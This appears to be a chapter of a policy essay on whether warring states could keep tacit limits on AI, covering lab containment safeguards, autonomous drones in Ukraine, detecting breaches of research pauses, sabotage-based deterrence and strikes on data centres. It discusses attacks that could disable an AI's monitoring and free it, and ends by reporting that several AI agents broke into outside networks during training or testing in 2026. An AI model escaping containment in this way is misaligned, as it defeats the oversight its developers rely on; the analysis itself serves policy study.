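A laboratory contains an AI system by restricting its network connections, monitoring what it does and keeping a way to shut it down. Attacking these safeguards could free the system, and if it spread, it might harm the attacker too. A cyberattack that disabled the monitoring while the AI kept running would clearly violate a ban on attacking these safeguards.

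Other actions a belligerent might take against a laboratory are harder to classify. A spy who steals a model has to get past some of the same barriers. Fujimoto and Benz describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Sabotage that ruined a training run would be compatible with containment, but the attackers might not know which servers ran the training and which monitored it. Bombing the whole data centre would destroy both sets of servers, and might be safer than a precise attack that went wrong, unless copies of the model were running elsewhere.

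The laws of war contain a partial precedent. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations when those attacks could release floods or radiation on civilians. China has joined it, but the United States has not ratified it. States may mark the protected sites with three orange circles in a row. American pilots observed a similar limit in Korea, before the rule existed, when they bombed the Suiho power station's generators but left its dam standing.

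Unlike a dam, however, a monitoring server is not easy to see, so a government would have to tell its enemy which systems to spare. It could then be tempted to place valuable military computers next to those systems or to call everything in the building a safeguard. Sparing only the safeguards would sacrifice little military advantage, because freeing an enemy's AI is unlikely to help win a war. Extending the protection to entire data centres would shelter the research that a belligerent might most want to stop.

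### Whether peacetime statements could mark a line in war

The declarations on gas had advantages that the Shenzhen understanding lacks. A treaty had already named the forbidden weapon, and Churchill announced how Britain would respond if Germany used it, while Bessent announced no response. He also described the understanding as unaffected by the competition for AI supremacy, so it may never have been meant to restrain the development of more powerful systems.

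The Lima statement is a stronger candidate. Both governments published its main point, the wording is short, and everyone already treats nuclear weapons as separate from other weapons. A president could repeat it on the first day of a war and expect the other side to recognise it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that new limits often build on older ones, as bans on chemical weapons did on ancient rules against poison, so the statement might help later proposals too. Its weakness is that it concerns who made the decision to use a nuclear weapon. A soldier could recognise a gas attack by its effects, but a nuclear explosion looks the same whether a president or a computer ordered it.

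Lamberth, Scharre and Horowitz also suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the rules that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted for their ships in 1972. It could set rules for how an autonomous vessel should behave near other ships, or how an armed one should signal that it is about to escalate. Those rules would matter most before a war, because once fighting began, navies would be trying to sink each other's vessels. Both sides might still follow the rules in waters they had left out of the fighting.

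The letter R worked as a focal point in Schelling's experiment because it was the only proposal. After Shenzhen, the two governments had several versions of their understanding to choose from. To use it in wartime, one of them would have to pick a version, announce it in words that commanders could apply, and say what it would do if the other side violated it.

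## What present wars show about limits on autonomous weapons

Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought with drones that depend less and less on their pilots. Each government could have stopped automating its drones at some point and watched whether the other stopped there too. Their war is therefore the closest available test of whether two well-equipped states would limit autonomous weapons. *Машинальный ответ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, also mentions weapons with AI elements in the conflicts around Iran and Gaza. In Gaza, though, only one side had much of this technology, so the other had little to hold back in return.

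### How jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera, usually to crash it and its explosive charge into a target. It needs one radio link to send the video back and another to receive commands.

A jammer near the target broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. As the drone flies closer to the jammer and further from the pilot, the noise eventually drowns out the commands. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose contact in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

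Software can steer the drone over that last stretch. While the radio link still works, the pilot marks a target in the picture. A small computer on the drone compares each new image with the previous ones and steers to keep the target in the centre. This needs no radio, so a jammer on the target no longer offers much protection.

The defender can respond by using stronger jammers or placing them further forward, so that the link fails before the pilot has found a target to mark. The attacker then needs software that can recognise a target from further away or search for one by itself. If satellite navigation is jammed too, a long-range drone also has to find its own way. As jamming improves, the software takes over from the pilot earlier in the flight, until it is choosing targets as well as steering, even if neither army has decided in favour of autonomous weapons.

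Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly some that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio and lets a pilot stay in control until impact. But the cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. For a strike 100 miles behind the front, autonomous guidance is more practical.

### What the software now decides

Software that steers first-person-view (FPV) drones on their final approach raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. With the software, one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. A guidance module costs $50 to $100,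 so equipping two drones costs at most $200 and saves at least six drones.

In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. By September 2026 its defence ministry was reporting a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry has an interest in promoting its programme, and a tenfold rise from a small base could still mean that human pilots guide most strikes. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. Passing that test doesn't show that a drone can tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one.

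A drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. CSIS found no system in Ukraine that handled every step from finding a target to attacking it. In December 2024, Ukrainian ground robots attacked without infantry near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, but operators were driving them remotely.

More recent reports describe machines that select targets. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI would direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If he is right, the Hornet fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, although people still choose the area and train the software on what to look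 for. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself.

It's hard to say how common autonomous attacks are, because public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armies had used drones capable of independent strikes in select cases but had not deployed them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

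### Whether either army has held back

Reporting on these drones includes no clear example of Russia or Ukraine withholding an autonomous weapon because it expected the other to do the same. This is weak evidence that no such restraint exists, since journalists mostly covered weapons in use, and an army might well hide one it was holding back. But public statements also suggest a lack of restraint. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, as telling The Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy."

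People still play a part in most strikes. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report, expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He warns that if a drone had to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He suggests that an operator first guide the drone to the target's area, then let it search alone. This is a small-scale version of the fear of losing control, and it leads to a safeguard rather than to giving up the weapon. The safeguard doesn't depend on what Russia does, so it is self-interest, not tacit restraint.

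Immature technology explains much of the remaining human role. The armies seem to have adopted each function once it worked well enough, whereas armies holding back by choice would be expected to leave reliable target-selection software unused. Some human control may be deliberate. Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators while people keep the decision to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026). But this is a forecast by companies, and it includes no claim that Ukraine would change course if Russia did.

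Dasdan (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the war in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper. He argues that each side went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years because competitive necessity overwhelmed hopes of coordination, and he treats this as evidence that states will fail to coordinate over AI. The growth shows that neither side accepted a limit on drones, but most of those drones had human pilots. It also can't show that competition defeated restraint unless one of the armies had tried restraint.

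The payoffs do fit his general argument. Better guidance helps an army whether or not its enemy has it, and the harm from both sides using it has not been so great that both would clearly prefer that neither did. Ukraine may see an added advantage in autonomy, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and software lets less skilled pilots hit their targets. The first of the five conditions, a shared reason to hold back, is therefore doubtful in this war.

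### Limits that have held in the same war

Russia has not openly attacked the territory of any NATO member, even though weapons for Ukraine pass through Poland and Romania. NATO countries have sent Ukraine tanks, missiles and aircraft but have not sent their own forces into combat against Russia. President Joe Biden stated both limits in March 2022, when he said that American troops would not fight Russia in Ukraine but would defend every inch of NATO territory. Schelling had seen the same distinction between sending equipment and sending troops in Indochina. NATO is not a belligerent, however, so the case resembles Washington's caution towards the Soviet Union during the Korean War more than restraint between the two armies at the front.

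Disputed incidents have tested this limit. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish and NATO leaders soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, though Ukraine at first rejected this. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied intending to hit targets there, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. NATO strengthened its air defences in the east but did not strike Russia.

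European governments also blame Russia for arson and sabotage on their territory, which Moscow denies. The limit therefore restrains open attacks better than secret ones. As with the disguised Soviet pilots in Korea, deniability lets both sides avoid publicly deciding whether to go to war.

Russia has also refrained from using nuclear weapons, despite repeated threats. Ukraine has none, so it could not have deterred Russia by threatening nuclear retaliation. In September 2022 American officials warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used them, and two months later Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats. Russia also had other ways to continue the war, and a nuclear strike near the front could have endangered its own troops. Fear of the American response was probably important, but there isn't enough public evidence to separate its effect from the other reasons.

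The limit on gas may have partly failed. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 that such attacks had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations. If they are correct, Russia has used a banned weapon on a small scale and, like Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China, against an enemy with no chemical weapons.

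A missile crossing a border and a nuclear explosion are both easy to recognise. Radar operators can track a missile into Poland, and nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for conventional bombardment. Either would also probably bring a response far worse than anything Russia has faced so far. A limit on autonomy has neither of these features. Two identical drones can hit identical trucks even though a pilot chose one target and software chose the other. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that nothing comparable exists for AI.

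Neither army has a strong reprisal to threaten either. Each already wants as many effective drones as it can build, so it can't easily threaten to punish the other's use of autonomous drones by using its own. It could threaten some other escalation, but few plausible threats would be proportionate. A Ukrainian government, for example, would be very unlikely to risk a wider war because a Russian drone had selected a truck as its target without human input.

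### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia and the United States were among the five that voted against, while China abstained.

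The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

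Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the conference that existing international law fully applied to these weapons and needed no updating, though he listed human control among the subjects for further work. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow also feared that rules against "killer robots" would cover highly automated systems that already existed. Campaigners suspected that Russia had tried to exclude observers from the debate to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

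Ukraine took the opposite position. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists it with China and Iran among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. This is compatible with Fedorov's ambition, because a state can prefer a mutual limit and still build the weapon until its enemy accepts one. A state's diplomatic position may therefore be a poor guide to what its army will do in the meantime.

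A failed treaty can still supply wording for a later tacit limit, as the Washington treaty of 1922 did for gas. But during about 15 hours of amendments at the Geneva talks, according to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates removed one of the more definite proposals, a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike. Compliance would have been hard to verify in battle, but both sides would at least have known what "human control" required. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the experts' September report as significantly watered down.

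### Whether battlefield drones are a fair test

A good objection is that this war provides little evidence about fear of losing control, because a runaway drone might kill a squad or hit an apartment block but wouldn't threaten either state. The two-player model supports this objection. Suppose the harm to each side from losing control (L) is 1 and the value of an unanswered advantage (w) is 10. A government facing a restrained enemy would then push ahead unless the risk of losing control exceeded 91 percent. If the enemy was pushing ahead too, no level of risk would make the government hold back. The model therefore predicts the behaviour seen in Ukraine, and that behaviour doesn't show what governments would do if L were enormous.

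We can learn more from the war about autonomous weapons in a conflict over Taiwan, where both sides would also face jamming, often over longer distances. A commander who lost contact with fifty drones on their way to an invasion fleet would have a strong reason to let them continue. To protect his own ships, he might restrict where the drones could search, as the expert in Ukraine recommended, but he probably wouldn't give them up.

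In the war, armies automated steering, then target recognition, then in some cases the choice of target, and each step solved an immediate problem. Human direction of research on self-improving AI could shrink in the same way, even though laboratories don't face jamming.

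## Whether a breach could be detected and punished

Soldiers attacked with chlorine start choking almost at once, and mustard gas usually blisters the skin within a day. Governments sometimes wanted more proof than that, as the Allies did over China, but the injuries were hard to miss. By contrast, if a laboratory let its AI systems train their successors without human direction, nothing outside the building would need to change. The economist Li Gan's paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long two rival states could keep up a pause in AI development. Gan points out that serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same chips. A government could therefore break a limit on research by giving different work to machines that its enemy already knew about.

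### What an enemy could see

Construction is the easiest sign of a breach to spot, though the evidence for this is judgement rather than measured detection rates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that undeclared data centres are easy to detect in satellite images. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect the building work for a superintelligence project to be visible from abroad, unless developers become able to split training among many sites or need far fewer chips.

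In a war, each side would try to blind the other's satellites and camouflage its own sites, but each would also search harder for the other's sites. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so a hidden site begun after the war started would probably be finished too late to matter in a war lasting months. The enemy's existing buildings would be the greater worry.

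Power lines, substations and cooling equipment show roughly how much computing a site can do, but not what the computing is for. Bombed grids and backup generators would make that estimate less accurate. Power rationing might reveal a little more. If a government cut power to factories and homes but kept one data centre running, its enemy would learn that the site mattered, but the site might be used only to plan truck routes.

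In peacetime, sales records and export licences help governments estimate how many advanced chips a rival owns. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to report every resale, and they propose software on each chip that estimates its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. War would end the cooperation that both measures need, since China would hardly leave American tracking software running on its chips. A war over Taiwan would also disrupt the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. Each side could then start from its last peacetime estimate and assume that the enemy's stock was growing slowly, but it could easily miss smuggled chips.

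Only spies and hackers could learn what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In a war, governments would dismiss foreign staff and cut laboratories off from outside networks, although some access arranged beforehand might survive. A state that reveals its evidence of cheating may also lose the ability to catch the next case. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) takes this dilemma from work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. A government might therefore know about a breach and say nothing, as Washington did about the Soviet pilots in Korea.

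War would improve one source of evidence, the behaviour of systems in use. The enemy's engineers could study every captured drone and network intrusion, and a sudden jump in ability would look suspicious. But by then the forbidden research would already have succeeded. The jump might also have an innocent cause, such as better data from the front.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. According to the paper, to be reassured, an enemy would have to believe both that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no others existed. To rule out hidden systems, the enemy might need to track large amounts of computing across a whole country.

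### Proving compliance without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive, inspections can show whether a state is cheating, and a limit could often leave both sides better off. They blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

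In one model, a state can secretly invest in arms while another state watches it. An attempt that succeeds reveals itself, and the watching state has some chance of noticing one that fails. If an attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in each period, and the watching state has a 10 percent chance of noticing a failed one, its total chance of finding out is 14.5 percent per period (5 percent plus a tenth of the remaining 95). A deal not to arm holds if that chance, multiplied by what the cheating state would lose when the deal ended, exceeds its expected gain from arming. The faster a state can arm and the more it would gain, the better the monitoring has to be.

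Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if each side monitors the other with its own spies, eavesdropping and overhead images, and "open" if states cooperate by admitting inspectors or reporting what they do. They prove that if openness gave the other side no military advantage, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In their account, the obstacle is that openness can also reveal things that help the other side militarily.

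Their main case is Iraq. It suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that the programmes continued. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had been so good at concealment that they did not expect any. The United States invaded the next year.

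The model allows for the watching state missing a breach, but not for it believing in a breach that never happened. The United States made that second mistake in Iraq, where it went to war over weapons that did not exist. A belligerent that expected its enemy to hide AI research well could do the same, by treating a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each superpower could monitor on its own.

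Warring states would not admit each other's inspectors, so a tacit limit between them has to work without inspections, like a closed deal. Coe and Vaynman expect closed deals to be hardest for weapons that resemble civilian goods, such as cyber weapons, and easier for weapons that don't, such as warships. AI research looks even more like civilian work than cyber weapons do.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about detecting a superintelligence project. They argue that it would look different from ordinary AI work, and that states could protect their secrets by keeping its training computers apart from those that run military AI. That separation is sensible in peacetime, but in a war, armed forces would want every chip they could get, and a government might well put research and military planning in the same building. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site's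 code and report only whether the site was complying. They call the idea speculative, and in a war each side would also have to let the enemy's software into its laboratories or trust software that the enemy could have altered.

In a later book, Vaynman finds that political upheaval can lead rivals to replace an informal understanding with a lightly monitored agreement. Warring states would find that step difficult, so a change of leader during a war could leave a tacit limit unsupported.

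### How slow detection weakens restraint

The basic condition for restraint in a repeated game, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), assumes that the enemy answers a breach after one round. The formula is easy to extend to slower detection. The extension below is derived from the standard model, not taken from a published estimate.

Suppose a round is one month and a breach goes unanswered for k months. The side that commits it receives T in each of those months and P in every month afterwards:

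T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + δ^k P/(1−δ).

Restraint is worth R/(1−δ). It is at least as good as a breach when T − δ^k(T−P) ≤ R, which means

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

In the table, the ratio on the right is either 0.5, its value under Axelrod's payoffs, or 0.75, which represents a case where a one-sided advantage is worth more. The third column assumes that a government cares equally about every month of the war, so δ depends only on how likely the war is to continue.

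| Months before an answer (k) | Lowest δ, ratio 0.5 | Average remaining length of war at that δ | Lowest δ, ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 months | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 5 months | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 9 months | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 18 months | 0.98 |

With a detection lag of six months, restraint makes sense only if both governments expect at least nine more months of war. A government that hoped to take Taiwan in ten weeks would have little reason to fear discovery. The lag also matters more than it did for gas, because a secret AI programme grows in value while it stays hidden. The formula keeps T constant, so the figures in the table are too optimistic.

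A breach that wins the war escapes punishment altogether. Let v be the chance that a secret programme brings lasting victory before the enemy can answer, so that its owner keeps receiving T. The condition becomes

(1−v)δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

At a ratio of 0.5 and a lag of three months, a 30 percent chance of victory raises the lowest workable δ from 0.79 to 0.89. If that chance is above 50 percent, no δ is high enough, even for a government that cares about the distant future as much as the present. Gas was very unlikely to win the Second World War before the other side could reply, but some people expect self-improving AI to win a war that quickly.

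### The critical window

Gan models the same problem in peacetime, with two countries that pause AI development and pay for shared monitoring. The follower is six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader's work and has less left to learn from it as the gap closes.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up faster. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond.

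Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the other side catches it cheating and both start racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. Detection happens at random times, so reaching that chance within a shorter window requires more monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, so with Gan's numbers the window must be at least 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window.

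| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months by month 18.9 of the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the pause can hold only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. Countries that are closer in strength have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short even on the first day of the pause.

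Gan chose these payoffs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also counts a country as beaten once its rival passes it. In his calibration, a cheating follower overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. A few months with better AI might matter a great deal during a war, so treating the overtaken country as beaten is more reasonable in wartime than in peacetime.

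War would affect the time available to respond to a breach in two opposing ways. The shared monitoring would disappear, and each side would have to rely on less effective methods. But response time shrinks as computing power grows, and a war over Taiwan could slow or reverse that growth by cutting off new chips. If both sides' chip stocks stayed fixed or shrank, their response time might stay the same for as long as the fighting lasted. This is an inference from the model, and it helps only if the response time was long enough to begin with.

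### Answering in kind

If Germany had used gas, Britain could have replied with gas, and most of the harm from the reply would have fallen on Germany. But a state that answered forbidden AI research with forbidden research of its own would add a second system that might escape control, and the damage could reach both countries.

Gan calculates that a country would carry out such a threat and restart its programme if the influence it expects to recover is worth more than the added cost and the added risk of catastrophe. With his main payoffs, the influence is worth 1.2 and the added cost and risk come to 0.8, so the country restarts. He then tests higher risks, with an 80 percent chance that a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so its threat is not credible. The threat works only after about six months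 of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and at the normal cost of monitoring the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The two-player model of loss of control leads to the same difficulty. A government whose estimate of the risk is above the higher threshold holds back even if the enemy pushes ahead, and an enemy that knows this need not fear that the government will respond by doing the same. Great fear of AI therefore gives a state good reason to restrain itself but makes it less able to restrain others. A less frightened government can more believably threaten to race, though it is also more tempted to start.

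### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a punishment that does not require building dangerous AI. They argue that great powers would disable a rival's project before it produced a system that could dominate the world or escape control, and that no government would dare to start one because all could foresee this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already exists. They doubt a voluntary pause would work because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, "making reciprocal restraint implausible".

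Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying. The next steps are hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model or making its chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. If those fail, a state might bomb the data centres, and at the top of the ladder it threatens targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they advise governments to make the ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

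Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, collects the main criticisms and replies in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He considers the case of China trying to stop an American project.

One criticism is that the line is unclear. A nuclear strike is a single event, while a country can enlarge its data centres and automate its research gradually, without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney reports two replies. The first is that uncertainty can also deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before being shot down, but Russia would probably send more of them if it knew that none would be. The second is that a state can show where its line is by starting with small attacks. This reply is less reassuring for a tacit limit, because the rival would learn where the line is by crossing it.

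Critics also doubt that China would attack. It might fear a fierce American response or expect to catch up by stealing the finished model. If it did attack, the United States might move its AI work underground or spread it over many sites. Defenders of the idea answer that advanced computing is still concentrated in a few places and that hardening it would take years. China could also make commanders reluctant to trust American models by claiming to have planted hidden flaws in them.

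Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to cripple it. If it did, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they usefully correct the claim that such deterrence already exists.

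Another drawback of hidden sabotage as a reprisal is that the victim may not notice it, because training runs often go wrong anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a government that thinks its engineers made a mistake will not learn that it crossed a line. Hidden sabotage can slow the enemy down, but to enforce a limit the attacker has to let the enemy know what happened and why.

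### Data centres as wartime targets

Delaney wrote that armed attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside the accepted rules between states. After the United States and Israel began a major assault on Iran, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and another drone came down close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. This account comes from an Amazon statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes all three as struck by drones or missiles, but Amazon's account is more precise.

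The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to the equipment. They disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and customers had trouble with banking and payments. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

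None of the reports describes anyone training advanced AI at the sites, and Iran was not punishing a breach of any limit on AI. But *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American armed forces used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude. The armed forces did not disclose whether the attacks affected them. A warring state could easily find a military reason to hit a commercial data centre.

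The attacks make a threat to bomb data centres more believable, and a war over Taiwan would do the same. Delaney remarks that once fighting had begun there, further attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. But a believable threat would not be enough to maintain a tacit limit if both sides were already bombing data centres to disrupt logistics and communications. Neither side could then threaten to start bombing them over AI research, and the enemy could not tell a reprisal from an ordinary air raid.

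Limiting strikes by geography might leave each side with a way to punish a breach. Armies could strike data centres near the fighting and spare those deep inside the United States and China, much as American bombers hit North Korea but stayed out of Manchuria. Each government could then announce that it was sparing the enemy's largest research sites and say what conduct would lead it to attack them. But the spared sites would also be doing legitimate military work, so sparing them would help the enemy's war effort, and a government losing ships might not tolerate that for long.

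If the sites at home were also under attack already, the only threats left would be much larger ones, such as blacking out cities or killing leaders. These threats would be hard to believe as a response to a breach that happened on a computer, particularly if the evidence came from one spy.

### Signals a state can send alone

A belligerent could try to make its restraint easier to see instead of waiting for the enemy to discover it. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. They write about peacetime, and about how a state would use AI rather than whether it would develop it, but their reasoning about which signals work also applies to limits on research.

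Promises alone don't reveal a state's intentions, because an aggressive state that wanted to avoid attack while it finished its project would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Spending money to show good intentions fails for a similar reason. The aggressive state has more to gain from extra time, so it would gladly spend the money too. A signal works better if breaking the promise triggers a penalty. Even then, the penalty may be too small, because a state that expects AI to make it dominant may not care about its reputation or about sums that seem large today. Its intentions could also change once it had the power.

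Several of Patell and Guest's proposals would probably lose most of their value in a war. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. But the enemy could not check the system, and the system's owner could change the document overnight. Congress could demand a say before the president launched a first strike, but this would not reassure the enemy once Congress had voted for war. A public promise might do better if it named a clear limit, as Roosevelt's did on gas. It would still depend on voters punishing a leader for breaking his word to the enemy, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do so even in peacetime.

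A more speculative idea could work better in wartime. A country could place many of its AI chips in a state it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The country would lose hardware, so nobody would have to rely on a leader's reputation. The enemy could also monitor the chips there.

War would test the arrangement. In the Gulf attacks, Iranian drones hit American computing hosted in the Emirates. A host would have to be neutral enough for both sides to leave it alone and strong enough to refuse their demands. It would also need a reliable connection to the chips' owner, but undersea cables are easy to cut. Patell and Guest warn that the owner might take its chips back by force. The owner's enemy would also still wonder how many chips it had kept at home, however many it had sent abroad.

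An "active shield" is a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an attack. Once a war has started, almost any use of it could count as a response.

A belligerent might instead close a large research site in view of satellites, by disconnecting its power lines and shutting down its cooling equipment. The paper does not propose this, but it follows from the same reasoning. The owner would lose the use of the site for as long as it stayed closed, and the enemy could notice if it started up again. This would be less risky than giving the chips away, because the owner could restart within days if the enemy did not reciprocate. However, the closure would not show whether other sites were still running, and it would work only if the enemy refrained from bombing the idle site to prevent its later use.

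## Breaches that no government ordered

A government carries out a reprisal to influence its enemy's next decision. When Britain threatened to answer gas with gas, it wanted Hitler to expect that ordering a gas attack would hurt Germany more than it helped. If the enemy government did not order the breach, a reprisal punishes it for a choice it never made, and that government may see the reprisal as the first deliberate breach. The sinking of the *Athenia* and the stray bombs on London in August 1940 both led to this kind of escalation.

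In those cases the German authorities could at least question the crews. After an AI system causes a breach, its operators have to work out what it did and why from computer records. Until they finish, their government may know no more about the breach than the enemy does.

A government can be partly to blame for a breach it did not order. If it lets a poorly tested system reach outside networks, it has chosen to take a risk, and the threat of punishment for accidents would encourage more care. A belligerent might even take such a risk to put pressure on its enemy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described threats that leave something to chance, in which a state creates a danger it cannot fully control so that its enemy will back down. If a state loosened its control over AI for this purpose, the enemy would have little reason to forgive the resulting accident.

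### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2026 several agents broke into outside networks while their developers were training or testing them.

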